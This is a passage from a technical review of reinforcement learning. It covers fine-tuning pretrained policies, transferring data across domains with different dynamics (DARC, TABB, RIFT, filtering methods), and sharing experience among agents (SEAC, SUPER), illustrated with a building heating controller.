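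The comparison is somewhat biased towards ANCHOR, because Cho and colleagues chose its settings for each task from a grid of 18 combinations. Its early drop stayed small under moderate changes to β₀ and T, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice of settings. Still, an engineer with one building can't run 18 trials in it. The selected values of T, 40,000 to 160,000 steps, would also keep a heating controller tied to its old policy for one to four and a half years.

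When the old policy is poor, the anchor has no useful behaviour to preserve. In the task where the robot hand moves an object, every method's score stayed near zero, and in a very large maze, ANCHOR finished with a lower score than it started with. Keeping β fixed isn't a general solution either, because it limited the final improvement when the pretrained policy was mediocre. Like kickstarting, ANCHOR applies its penalty only to states in the new buffer, so it would probably not preserve the controller's behaviour in frost over the summer. An engineer would have to add stored winter states to the penalty.

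### How long the dip lasts

A deep drop in performance may be acceptable if it is short. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports recovery times for its method, HiP3. HiP3 learns a model of the environment and uses it to pretrain a pool of policies. At every step, a selection rule picks one policy from the pool. HiP3 fine-tunes only the selected policy and doesn't keep the old data.

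The test covered eight settings with three seeds each, using two simulated running robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. In half the settings, the online environment had stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and a changed reward. Performance dipped, then returned to its starting level after a median of 12,000 steps. Of the 24 runs, 18 recovered within 20,000 steps and all 24 within 38,000. Median recovery times ranged from 17,000 to 26,000 steps for Hopper and from 7,000 to 11,000 for HalfCheetah.

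Changing the environment made the dips deeper but hardly longer. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the average drop was 7.9 points in the unchanged environments and 12.7 in the changed ones. A dip's length was measured up to the first check at which performance was back at its old level, so performance could have dipped again later.

How long 12,000 steps takes depends on the machine. A robot that acts 100 times a second takes two minutes. The heating controller takes 125 days, and would take 13 months for 38,000 steps. If the same figures applied to a building, a dip in performance that began in November could last all winter. The tests also made 15 updates per step, and recovery might take longer with fewer updates.

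In four tests, the same paper compared policies trained offline to maximise the model's predicted return with more pessimistic policies that stayed where the model was most certain. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning in the unchanged environment, the pessimistic policies averaged 86 and the optimistic ones 57. In the changed environment, the pessimistic policies averaged 34 and the optimistic ones 68. A policy that stays close to its data is a good starting point if the new domain resembles the old one, but it can be a poor one if the domain has changed.

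Since even HiP3's performance dips, the paper advises engineers to keep the offline policy as a fallback during early fine-tuning, or to delay aggressive updates. Keeping a frozen copy takes almost no extra resources, and algorithms that learn from a replay buffer can keep training while it runs the building. The learner still has to act some of the time, because the frozen policy's transitions can't correct Q-values that overestimate the new actions the learner has come to prefer. An engineer could let the learner control a few rooms first, with the frozen policy ready to take over when the temperature in any of them falls too low.

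## Reusing data from a source domain with different dynamics

Most of the fine-tuning experiments reused old data from the agent's own environment. An engineer may instead have years of records from other buildings, or a simulator that can produce as many transitions as needed, but only a few weeks of data from the new building. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls learning from such a mixture off-dynamics reinforcement learning. The source and target domains have the same states, actions and rewards but different dynamics, and the aim is a high return in the target domain. If both datasets are fixed and the agent can't collect more data from either domain, the problem is usually called cross-domain offline reinforcement learning.

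A common test gives the learner 1 million source transitions and 5,000 target transitions. The heating controller would take 52 days to collect those 5,000. Lyu and colleagues kept their target datasets this small because, with many more target transitions, an ordinary offline algorithm could learn a good policy without any source data.

### How pooling teaches moves that the target does not allow

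The simplest approach is to train on the pooled source and target data. Suppose a delivery robot is at a door on the short route to a parcel. In the source warehouse the door is open, and driving forward leads to a state worth 9. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way, driving forward is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A detour is worth 6 in both warehouses. In the target warehouse the door is locked, so driving forward leaves the robot where it was. It then has to take the detour, so driving forward is worth only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

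If half the samples of this action come from the target, a robot that keeps driving forward gives the action a value V that satisfies

V = 0.5 × 8.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V

The solution is 7.4, higher than the detour's 6, so in the target the robot pushes against the locked door indefinitely. The robot would prefer the detour only if more than 78% of the samples of this action came from the target. If the learner samples in proportion to dataset size, about 0.5% do, and collecting more source data lowers that share further.

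Pooling does no harm if the error doesn't change the ranking of actions. If the detour were worth 7.5, the robot would choose correctly, although it would still overestimate the value of driving forward.

### DARC: correcting the rewards

An agent can train in the source domain with a penalty for transitions that would be unlikely in the target domain. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) derives the size of this penalty and calls the method DARC (Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers).

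The derivation compares two probability distributions over whole episodes. The desired one follows the target's dynamics and makes an episode exponentially more likely the more reward it earns:

p(episode) ∝ p(s₁) · Π p_target(s′ | s, a) · exp(Σ r)

The other describes what a policy π actually does in the source:

q(episode) = p(s₁) · Π p_source(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s)

DARC looks for the policy that minimises KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log q − log p over the policy's own episodes. The starting-state terms cancel and the products turn into sums. Minimising the divergence is then the same as maximising the average of

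Σ [r − log π(a | s) + Δr], where Δr = log p_target(s′ | s, a) − log p_source(s′ | s, a)

The term −log π rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. Algorithms such as SAC already include it, so only Δr is new. Δr is zero when a transition is equally likely in both domains and negative when it is more likely in the source.

Computing Δr directly would require a model of each domain's dynamics. Eysenbach and colleagues instead train two classifiers to estimate the probability that a sample came from the target. One receives the state, action and next state, and the other receives only the state and action. Bayes' rule links their outputs to the ratio of transition probabilities:

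Δr = log [p(target | s, a, s′) / p(source | s, a, s′)] − log [p(target | s, a) / p(source | s, a)]

If the first classifier gives 0.1 for "target" and the second gives 0.5, the correction is log(0.1/0.9) − log(0.5/0.5), or about −2.2, because the transition is nine times as likely in the source. If the second classifier also gave 0.1, the correction would be zero. The state and action would be rarer in the target data, but there would be no evidence that they lead to a different next state. When Eysenbach and colleagues removed the second classifier, performance dropped considerably.

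For the robot at the door, the correction lowers the value of driving forward from 8.1 to 5.9, just below the detour's 6. An exact classifier would give an impossible transition an unlimited penalty, but one trained on few target transitions is less certain, so the penalty here is only 2.2. Eysenbach and colleagues also add noise to the classifier's inputs to keep it from memorising them. Whether a moderate penalty changes the robot's choice depends on the reward scale. If every reward were ten times as large, driving forward would be worth 81 − 2.2 = 78.8 against the detour's 60, and the robot would still choose the locked door.

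DARC alternates between collecting data and learning. In the experiments, the agent took about ten source steps for every target step. DARC uses the target transitions only to train the classifiers, and SAC trains the policy on source transitions with corrected rewards.

### What DARC assumes and guarantees

One of the method's two assumptions is that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source. For example, if sunlight warms the target room while the heater is off, but the source rooms have no windows, the agent can never practise waiting for the sun.

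The best target policy must also have nearly the same return in the source as in the target, with a difference of at most 2R√(ε/2), where R is the highest possible return and ε is a tolerance. Suppose a heat pump always starts in the target but starts only 10% of the time in the source. Every transition in the target is possible in the source, so the first assumption holds, but a policy that relies on the pump leaves the source rooms cold on most days. DARC would give a bonus of log(1/0.1) = 2.3 when the pump starts and an enormous penalty when it doesn't, so the agent would learn to leave the pump off, although using it is the best choice in the target.

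Under these assumptions, the DARC policy's return in the target domain, including the bonus for varied actions, is at most 4R√(ε/2) below the best possible. With R = 100 and ε = 0.00125, the best target policy's return may differ by up to 5 between the domains, and DARC's shortfall is at most 10. The guarantee covers a policy that exactly maximises the corrected reward, so classifier errors add to the shortfall.

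Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four simulated tasks, three in which the target robot has a disabled joint and one in which a running robot meets an obstacle in the target. On three of the four, DARC matched or beat the final performance of learning directly in the target, with 5 to 10 times fewer target transitions. Ordinary fine-tuning did as well as DARC on two tasks. DARC succeeded on the obstacle task even though the task does not strictly meet the first assumption, because the robot can bounce off the obstacle only in the target. DARC worked best when the source allowed many ways of doing the task and only some failed in the target. The source dynamics also need some randomness, which an engineer can add as noise.

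### Weighting, filtering and rewriting source data

Importance weighting multiplies each source transition's contribution to the loss by p_target / p_source, the ratio that re-weighted targeting also uses, which is 1/9 in the example. But Hemo, Sefi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* that this ratio can become extremely large. If both domains are deterministic and lead to different next states, it is either zero or infinite. DARC uses the logarithm of the ratio, which grows much more slowly, so a ratio of 1,000 becomes a bonus of 6.9. Weighting by the ratio itself performed poorly in the experiments of Eysenbach and colleagues.

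Filtering methods discard the source transitions that match the target domain least. IGDF, for example, learns a score that is high for next states consistent with the target's dynamics. VGDF discards a source transition if the value of its next state is far from the value expected under the target's dynamics.

OTDF uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move one set of points onto another with the least total movement, measured by a chosen distance. Suppose three source transitions at half power warmed a room by 0.5, 0.6 and 1.5 degrees, and three target transitions warmed it by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. Minimizing the total squared distance pairs them in order, with moves of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 degrees. The 1.5-degree source transition moves farthest, so a filter would drop it first. OTDF applies the same idea to whole transitions.

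Selecting only for matching dynamics can discard the most useful data. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a source dataset for a one-legged robot. Half of it was random behaviour under the target's dynamics, and half was expert behaviour on a robot with a larger head. IGDF, set to keep a quarter of the data, kept only random behaviour, and the resulting policy scored 39 on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is expert. The new filter, DVDF, also takes into account how much better each action was than the average action in its state. It kept some of both kinds of data, and the resulting policy scored 67.

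DVDF can go wrong when the source data comes from several domains, because it rates all actions on one scale. An action can look poor compared with the best in the pool and still be the best available under its own dynamics. In *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) mixed expert data from the target with mediocre data from an altered robot, and DVDF kept much of the mediocre data. A method that first sorts the recordings by their dynamics scored 63, against 46 for DVDF. An engineer with logs from twenty buildings should therefore compare actions within each building before comparing buildings.

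Other methods change the source transitions. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning*, train a model that turns source transitions into ones resembling a small set of expert recordings from the target domain. The recordings contain no rewards, so a second model estimates the reward of each converted transition.

*RIFT* (Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh, 2026) instead transfers differences between transitions. For example, two source transitions may move a robot forward equally far while one uses less effort. RIFT uses optimal transport to pair low-reward source transitions with high-reward ones, and fits a simple formula to the difference between them. It then applies the formula to low-reward target transitions to produce up to 1,000 synthetic transitions for training. The transferred improvement may not suit the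 target domain, and the method cannot detect when it doesn't.

Hemo and colleagues use the simulator only to reduce noise in estimates made from real data, a technique known as control variates. Suppose four real transitions have an average learning target of 5.0. Simulating the same four states and actions gives an average of 6.5, while the simulator's average over thousands of typical transitions is 6.0. The four transitions were therefore 0.5 more favourable than usual, and the corrected estimate is 5.0 − (6.5 − 6.0) = 4.5. The simulator's error of 1.5 cancels because it is in both simulated averages. If the real and simulated quantities have a correlation of 0.9, the best version of this correction removes 81% of the variance that comes from sampling only a few transitions. The method requires a simulator that can start from any state recorded in the real system.

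### TABB: correcting the Bellman backup

Two transitions can look alike and still have very different consequences. A robot may lift its leg to the same angle in both domains, then land safely in the source and fall in the target because its upper body is heavier there. Liu and Long (2026), in *Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore judge a source transition by its effect on the learning target. Their method, TABB, computes a mismatch:

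mismatch = |(r + γV(s′)) − (r̂ + γV(ŝ′))|

The first bracket uses the recorded reward and next state. The second uses the reward r̂ and next state ŝ′ that a learned model predicts for the same state and action in the target domain. This model trains on both datasets and then on target data alone. The value function V learns from target transitions, so differences between two value functions can't add to the mismatch.

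Suppose a source transition has a reward of 0.6 and leads to a state worth 10, while the predicted reward is 0.5 and the predicted state is worth 8. With γ = 0.9, the two learning targets are 9.6 and 7.7, so the mismatch is 1.9. Each transition's weight is exp(−mismatch) divided by the sum of exp(−mismatch) over the source transitions in the batch. If the batch's other two source transitions have mismatches of 0.1 and 0.5, the three weights are 9%, 54% and 37%. As with DARC, the weights depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would give the best-matching transition about 98% of the weight.

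Unlike re-weighted targeting, TABB keeps the recorded next state and changes only how much the transition counts, so it can reduce the bias in the Q-function without removing it. Liu and Long prove that the true error is at most the mismatch plus (1 + γL)ε, where ε is the predictor's error and L limits how fast V changes between states. With only a few weeks of target data, ε may be large.

When 10,000 source transitions were replayed in the target environment, those with a larger measured mismatch had larger true errors on both tasks tested. Ranking the same transitions by optimal-transport distance was unreliable, and on one task the true error fell as the distance grew.

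TABB trains its policy only on target data. When Liu and Long also let the policy imitate source actions, the score fell from 65 to 23 on one task with restricted joints and from 42 to 9 on another. Source data can apparently help an agent judge actions even when those actions are poor ones to copy.

### What the ODRL benchmark found in 2024

Before the ODRL benchmark, researchers often tested methods on environments they had built themselves, so results were hard to compare. Lyu and colleagues built ODRL with 80 tasks for four simulated robots. In each of these tasks, friction or gravity in the target domain is 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 times its source value, or the target robot has restricted joints or limbs of a different size. ODRL also includes 18 maze tasks with altered maps and 24 tasks for a robot hand with restricted joints or shortened fingers.

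In the main experiments, the agents took 1 million steps in the source domain and 100,000 in the target domain. That is a small number of target steps for a simulated robot, but the heating controller would need nearly three years to take them. Lyu and colleagues ran some of the tasks, with five seeds each.

No method did best on every task. PAR, which lowers the reward of source transitions that fit a learned representation of the target domain poorly, did best on the locomotion tasks but failed on the robot-hand tasks, where only DARC and SAC with importance weights did comparatively well. No method earned a meaningful return in the mazes.

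SAC trained on pooled data without any correction did well under many kinds of shift. This may be because, as the locked door example suggests, pooling fails only when its errors change which action looks best. Training SAC in the source and then fine-tuning it in the target did better on some tasks, but often did poorly when gravity or the robot's body had changed.

Better source datasets did not reliably produce better target policies, even when the source data came from an expert. A larger shift in dynamics did not always make a task harder either. For example, almost every method did well with a four-legged robot whose ankles were severely restricted.

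Source performance was also a poor guide to target performance. On a task with reduced friction, VGDF did well in the target domain but badly in the source, while DARC learned a relatively good source policy but typically did badly in the target. Although this comparison covers only two tasks, it shows that a controller's score in a simulator isn't enough to decide whether to install it.

### Newer results with 5,000 target transitions

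Liu and Long tested TABB on 12 locomotion tasks and 8 robot-hand tasks. Won and colleagues tested RIFT on 24 locomotion settings with changed gravity or body shape. Both studies used about 1 million source transitions, 5,000 target transitions and five seeds. The table gives the average score per task, calculated from the published totals. Pooled IQL is the plain offline algorithm trained on the source and target data together.

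| Method | 12 tasks: body shape, joints, friction | 8 robot-hand tasks | 24 settings: gravity, body shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled IQL | 27.2 | 37.6 | 28.2 |
| DARA (DARC for fixed datasets) | 24.8 | 31.5 | 28.0 |
| BOSA (restricts learning to supported data) | 15.3 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| OTDF | 35.4 | 37.2 | 34.1 |
| MOBODY (generates transitions from a learned model) | 37.6 | 41.7 | not tested |
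| STC (corrects source transitions, then filters) | not tested | not tested | 43.6 |
| TABB | 48.7 | 56.7 | not tested |
| RIFT | not tested | not tested | 54.9 |

The newest methods clearly beat pooling, while DARA and BOSA match it or do worse. This partly confirms and partly updates ODRL's finding about pooled training. Still, no method is best everywhere. TABB was best on 9 of the 12 locomotion tasks and 7 of the 8 hand tasks, and RIFT on 16 of 24 settings. Neither study includes the other's method, and TABB's tasks leave out changes in gravity, while RIFT's leave out the robot hand.

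Liu and Long's results also help explain why better source data can hurt. On a four-legged robot with restricted joints and expert target data, pooled IQL scored 60 with medium-quality source data but only 19 when the source data mixed medium and expert behaviour. TABB scored 84 and 90 respectively, so better source data helped once the method controlled its influence. Both studies train policies on fixed datasets, so neither tests ODRL's finding about fine-tuning.

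The gains over pooling depend on how well the plain algorithm was tuned. Won and colleagues also ran their own IQL baseline, choosing for each task whether to draw half of every batch from the target or train on target data alone. This baseline averaged 44.9 over eight tasks, compared with published averages of 29.1 for pooled IQL, 38.7 for OTDF and 45.8 for STC. A plain algorithm with a sensible share of target data therefore came close to the best earlier correction method. RIFT averaged 56.4, so its advantage over the tuned baseline is less than half its advantage over published pooled IQL. Both RIFT and the tuned baseline used target returns to choose the option for each task, which an engineer could do only by running both policies in the building.

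A policy trained this way may also perform badly if the target changes later, as a building does when a heater ages or the owner replaces the windows. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a one-legged robot on source data and a full-size target dataset, then restricted its joints. Its score fell by 41% under a medium restriction and by 72% under a severe one. With a tenth of the target data, the drops were larger at every level of restriction. Their method, DROCO, trains several models of the target and uses the most pessimistic of their predictions when it learns from source transitions.

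### Choosing between pooling, correcting and discarding

The easiest first step is to train two policies without correcting for the difference in dynamics, one on target data alone and one on batches drawn half from each domain, as in RLPD. A correction method is worth using only if it beats the better of the two. If the policy trained on target data alone wins, the engineer should discard the source data or correct it rather than pool it as is.

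The best method depends largely on the amount of target data. Hemo and colleagues estimated Q-values for a simulated humanoid using a simulator with the wrong gravity. Plain mixing of real and simulated data had the smallest error when real data was scarcest. Beyond about 2,000 real samples, control variates did better, and mixing with a large simulated share was worse than using real data alone. Corrections also need some target data to work. RIFT beat the tuned baseline with 1,000 and 2,500 target transitions but did worse with 500.

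The heating controller collects 500 transitions in five days and 2,000 in three weeks. These thresholds come from simulated robots and won't carry over exactly, but it will probably still be better to pool the source and target data at first, then correct for the difference in dynamics once there is enough target data to estimate the correction. The bounds of Chai and colleagues suggest that the engineer should eventually stop using the source data.

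The size of the dynamics gap matters as well. When Hemo and colleagues fine-tuned a two-legged robot, the methods performed about equally under small and medium gaps. Under a large gap, plain mixing and PAR got worse, while control variates and VGDF held up. A small gap therefore rarely justifies a complicated correction. Under a large one, the choice depends on what the engineer has:

- With a simulator that still runs, DARC's reward correction is an option, provided that the simulator can produce everything that happens in the target.
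- With a simulator that can also restart from recorded states, control variates avoid the simulator's bias.
- With only fixed logs, TABB's weights are a better choice than similarity scores, and the policy should imitate only actions from the target.

Discarding works best on individual transitions. In DVDF's tests, keeping half the source data usually gave better results than keeping a quarter or all of it. Discarding everything makes sense when the domains share almost no useful transitions. For example, a log from a building with radiators may be useless for one with underfloor heating, where 15 minutes of full power barely changes the room temperature. The engineer can check whether a few per cent of the source transitions hold nearly all the weight. If they do, the million source transitions amount to a much smaller dataset, and it may be better to keep the old controller running while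 collecting more data from the building.

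## Sharing experience between agents that learn at the same time

Running several agents at once collects data from a new building faster. A building with 20 similar rooms and a controller in each produces 1,920 transitions a day, compared with 96 from a single room. But if each controller learns only from its own room, all 20 go through the same cold start. Experience sharing lets each controller also learn from the others' transitions.

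The agents may act in separate copies of an environment or in the same one, as robots in a warehouse do. In a shared environment, each agent's rewards also depend on the other agents, whose behaviour changes as they learn.

### What agents can share and what it costs

Agents can exchange transitions, network weights, gradients (adjustments to the weights computed from one batch of data), advice on single actions, or finished policies. The table gives rough sizes for a heating controller that reads three numbers and chooses among three actions, using a network with two hidden layers of 64 units and 4,611 weights in total. Each number takes 4 bytes.

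| What the controller sends | Data per recipient | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every transition | 3 KB a day | Temperatures and heating hours, which hint at when people are in |
| Its weights, once a day | 18 KB a day | No readings directly, but sometimes traces of them |
| A gradient after every step | 1.8 MB a day | The same, in finer detail |
| A request for advice at every step | 1.5 KB a day, reply included | The current state of the room |
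| A finished policy, once | 18 KB in all | How the controller behaves in any state |

Advice needs the least data, but the reply has to arrive before the agent acts. Transitions can be sent as late as the end of the day, but they need the most data when the robot has a camera. One uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 KB, so a robot that records ten images a second produces more than 5 GB an hour.

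### Shared Experience Actor-Critic

Transitions from another agent fit easily into a replay buffer, but policy-gradient methods normally learn only from the agent's own recent behaviour. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt such a method to use other agents' experience. Their algorithm, SEAC, gives each agent two networks: an actor, which is its policy π, and a critic V, which estimates the return from what the agent observes. After each step, agent i computes

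loss = −log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) · δᵢ − λ Σ wₖ · log πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) · δₖ, summed over the other agents k

Here o is an observation, a is an action, and δ = r + γVᵢ(o′) − Vᵢ(o) is the TD error according to agent i's critic. It is positive when a step turned out better than expected, and lowering the loss makes the actions in such steps more likely. The term before the sum is the ordinary loss on the agent's own step, and the sum adds the other agents' steps, weighted by λ. Christianos and colleagues used λ = 1 and found similar results over a wide range of values, though values near 0 lose the benefit of sharing.

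The importance weight corrects for the other agent's behaviour:

wₖ = πᵢ(aₖ | oₖ) / πₖ(aₖ | oₖ)

Suppose that in some situation the controller next door chooses half power 50% of the time, while this controller would choose it 20% of the time. Out of 100 such situations, the neighbour's records contain 50 cases of half power, where this controller would have produced 20. Weighting each case by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 makes the 50 count as 20. If δ is positive, the controller becomes more likely to choose half power, but the update is 0.4 times as large as it would be for a step of its own. The same weight multiplies the other agents' terms in the critic's loss.

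Large weights are dangerous because one lucky step could change the policy sharply. If the neighbour had chosen an action that it picks only 2% of the time, the weight would be 10. In the experiments, most weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, because agents that learn from the same data end up with similar policies.

The derivation assumes that each agent can treat the others as part of the environment, and that swapping two agents' places would leave the rewards and dynamics unchanged, though the agents don't need identical rewards. The weight corrects only for differences in behaviour, so experience from a neighbouring room with thinner walls would still need a correction for that room's dynamics.

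Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC with five seeds on tasks where rewards are rare. They compared it with agents that learn separately and with agents that train a single shared policy. The table gives final returns.

| Task | Separate learning | One common policy | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators must corner one prey | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Three agents collect food on a 15 × 15 grid (share collected) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
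| Four robots deliver shelves, small warehouse | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Four robots deliver shelves, larger warehouse | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

In the warehouses, SEAC began to improve after about 1/N of the steps that separate learners needed, where N is the number of agents. With four robots, the cold start was therefore about a quarter as long. The group did not need less experience in total, since four robots collect four times as much per step. Sharing added less than 3% to the running time on average.

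Christianos and colleagues suggest that SEAC reaches higher final returns because its agents improve at similar rates but can still develop different behaviors, which helps them coordinate. When warehouse robots learn separately, the one that learns first makes the deliveries and leaves the others few rewards to learn from. More data can't be the only reason for the higher returns, because the single policy shared by all agents also trained on everyone's experience.

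### SUPER: passing on only the surprises

Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024), in *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, share far less. Their algorithm, SUPER, adds one step to Q-learning with replay buffers:

1. Each agent acts and stores its new transitions in its own buffer.
2. It computes the absolute TD error of each new transition and compares it with the errors of its last 1,500 transitions. If the new error is at least as large as the 150th largest of these, the agent sends the transition to all the others.
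3. The others put the transition into their buffers unchanged.
4. Each agent draws a batch from its own buffer and learns from it.

The number 150 comes from the bandwidth, which is the share of its transitions that an agent aims to pass on. The bandwidth here is 0.1, and 0.1 × 1,500 = 150. If the 150th largest error is 0.8, the agent shares a transition with an error of 1.0 but not one with an error of 0.3. The threshold moves with the agent's recent errors, so the agent keeps sharing about a tenth of its transitions as its estimates improve.

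SUPER requires that all agents have the same observations and actions and that the environment reacts to them in the same way. In the two-player version of the video game Space Invaders, each player has a fixed colour, so one player's records would have misled the other. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added a coloured bar to the screen to show which player the agent controls, and swapped the players at random between episodes. Under the same requirement, two controllers in a building could not share experience without modification if only one had a half-power setting.

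The seven test domains were Space Invaders, three MeltingPot tasks that reward coordination, and three PettingZoo tasks. The PettingZoo tasks were Pursuit, where eight pursuers must surround randomly moving targets; Battle, where two teams fight; and Adversarial Pursuit, where prey avoid predators. The baselines were the same Q-learning algorithm without sharing, a single policy trained for all agents, SEAC, and MADDPG, whose critics take every agent's observations and actions as input during training.

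| Domain | Training steps | No sharing | SUPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 800,000 | 181.4 | 454.5 |
| Battle | 150,000 | −19.0 | 5.5 |
| Adversarial Pursuit | 300,000 | −719.8 | −506.3 |

SUPER beat Q-learning without sharing in all seven domains. The single policy did worse than SUPER in Pursuit, about as well in Battle and better in Adversarial Pursuit. In Pursuit, SEAC scored below even Q-learning without sharing and needed about 8 million steps to catch up. That gap is weak evidence about how to share experience, because SEAC uses each transition once, while Q-learning reuses transitions from its buffer.

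The more informative tests change only what the agents share. In Pursuit, agents that shared every transition ended up performing slightly worse than agents that shared none, and performance peaked at bandwidths between 0.01 and 0.1. Sharing a small number of randomly chosen transitions also brought no significant gain, so the agents had to both limit how much they shared and choose it well.

The limit seems to matter because it controls how much of an agent's new data comes from other agents. At a bandwidth of 0.1, each of the eight pursuers receives seven transitions from the others for every ten of its own, so about 41% of its new data comes from other agents. At 0.01, the share is under 7%. With full sharing it is 88%, so little of the agent's new data shows the consequences of its own current behaviour.

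### Where the evidence disagrees

An earlier study reached a different conclusion about TD errors. In *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Souza, Ramos and Ralha (2019) trained two agents, each balancing a pole on its own cart, and counted the episodes each needed to master the task. After every episode, each agent sent the other up to 128 transitions. The researchers compared four ways to choose these transitions.

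In focused sharing, the receiver divides the possible states into boxes, counts its transitions for each box and action, and gives the sender a list of the combinations with ten or fewer. The sender then picks at random from its own transitions for the listed combinations. The other methods choose transitions at random from the whole buffer, by TD error, or by TD error within the listed combinations.

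Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) also tried sharing experience by TD error in *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*. Their framework, SAPIENS, connects ten Q-learning agents that act in separate copies of a task.

| Study | What the agents sent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Souza and colleagues | Random transitions | 318 episodes, the same as a lone agent |
| | Random transitions from the receiver's gaps | 154 episodes against 318 |
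| | Transitions with large TD errors | 460 episodes against 300, and 26 of 100 agents failed |
| | Large TD errors within the receiver's gaps | 207 episodes against 300, and 5 of 100 agents failed |
| Nisioti and colleagues | Transitions with large TD errors | Worse for every group that shared |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | The top tenth by TD error | Better in all seven domains |
| Christianos and colleagues, Q-learning version | An equal number from every buffer | Higher returns on one of two tasks, less variance on the other |

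In the experiment in the last row, sharing improved Q-learning, though it helped less than in SEAC, so unselective sharing can be useful. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite the same experiment as one in which sharing did not improve Q-learning.

Souza and colleagues point to the receiver's buffer as a source of the harm. It gave every newly arrived transition the highest priority for replay, so a steady stream of arrivals may have kept the agent from replaying older experience before the buffer discarded it. Nisioti and colleagues point to the priorities computed by the sender. A transition that surprises one agent may be familiar to another, and learning from the wrong priorities can destabilise the receiver. They note that receivers could recompute the priorities with their own Q-functions.

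SUPER also ranks transitions by the sender's errors, and its receivers also replay by priority, so neither explanation is complete. The number of shared transitions may account for part of the difference. A pole-balancing episode lasts at most 200 steps, and far fewer early in training, so receiving 128 transitions per episode could outnumber the agent's own. SUPER's agents also judge each transition once, when it is new, while the other two studies drew from the whole buffer using stored errors that may have been out of date. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested a version of SUPER that picks transitions with probability proportional to their errors. It did no better than the fixed threshold and often worse, but it usually matched or beat no sharing.

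Focused sharing cut the waiting time by 51% but barely reduced the total experience needed, since two agents that each take 154 episodes use 308 between them, compared with 318 for one agent alone. Larger groups gained little more. The median was 254 episodes for one agent, 111 for two, 99 for four and 123 for ten, perhaps because each agent in a group of ten could receive more than 1,000 transitions per episode from the others. Sharing may still suit an operator with 20 buildings, since each building has a shorter period of poor heating.

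### Who should be connected to whom

Nisioti and colleagues mainly study which agents share experience with each other. Their agents combine elements to craft new ones, such as earth and water into mud, and receive larger rewards for more advanced products. They compared a fully connected group, a ring, a "small world" (mostly local links with a few long ones) and a dynamic pattern, in which agents work in pairs and an agent sometimes visits another pair for ten episodes.

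Sharing did not help on a task with a single path to the best product. The fully connected agents had the most varied buffers but changed their behaviour most often, and this instability apparently cancelled the gain from extra exploration.

In another task, two paths each ended in a mediocre product, and making the best product required abandoning both halfway and combining their results. The dynamic groups made it in 65% of runs, the rings in 20% and the fully connected groups in none. When all agents copy each other, the whole group settles on the first decent path. However, groups that shared nothing were not significantly worse than the dynamic ones on this task. The dynamic groups clearly beat all the alternatives on a task with ten paths, only one of them best, which is stronger evidence for their sharing pattern.

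Larger groups improved the results of the sparsely connected patterns but did not fix the poor results of the fully connected one. In a further test with 20 agents and two routes to a reward, full connection did worse when agents sent batches of 36 transitions, but worked when they sent six or fewer after every episode. Heating controllers face a similar risk. Twenty controllers that share everything could all settle on running the heaters all night, which keeps rooms comfortable, before any learns to preheat shortly ahead of opening time.

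If the agents' surroundings differ, the connections should also depend on which agents face similar conditions. Garant, da Silva and colleagues (2017) use supervisors for this in *Context-Based Concurrent Experience Sharing in Multiagent Systems*. Each supervisor collects recent transitions from its agents and summarises the conditions each one faces as a short list of averages. It passes transitions only among agents whose lists are close, and regroups the agents as conditions change. In a simulated network of hundreds of agents that handle tasks or forward them to neighbours, this improved performance significantly, even with noisy summaries. A building's supervisor could likewise group sunny rooms separately from shaded ones.

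### Choosing a teacher by uncertainty

The methods so far either fix in advance which agents send experience or let every agent send it. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castagna and Dusparic, 2023) instead lets the agents choose a teacher from among themselves at each exchange.

Each agent estimates how unfamiliar a transition is using two networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict its output on transitions the agent has seen, so the prediction error is small for familiar transitions and large for new ones. Earlier versions fed only the state into the networks, while Castagna and Dusparic also feed in the action, reward and next state. Their estimate rose when an agent tried a new action in a familiar state, but the older one stayed flat.

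An exchange then goes as follows:

1. Every agent keeps its recent transitions, each with the uncertainty the agent had when it collected it.
2. After a set number of episodes, the agent with the lowest average uncertainty becomes the source. An alternative is to pick the agent with the best recent returns.
3. Every other agent estimates its own uncertainty about the source's transitions and subtracts the source's. If the receiver's uncertainty is 0.8 and the source's was 0.2, the gap is 0.6.
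4. The receiver learns from the transitions with the largest gaps, up to a fixed number.

Like focused sharing, the method looks for what the receiver lacks, but it also requires the sender to be familiar with what it shares. Castagna and Dusparic compared it with no transfer and with advice. In one advice method, a jury of three trained agents tells an uncertain learner what to do.

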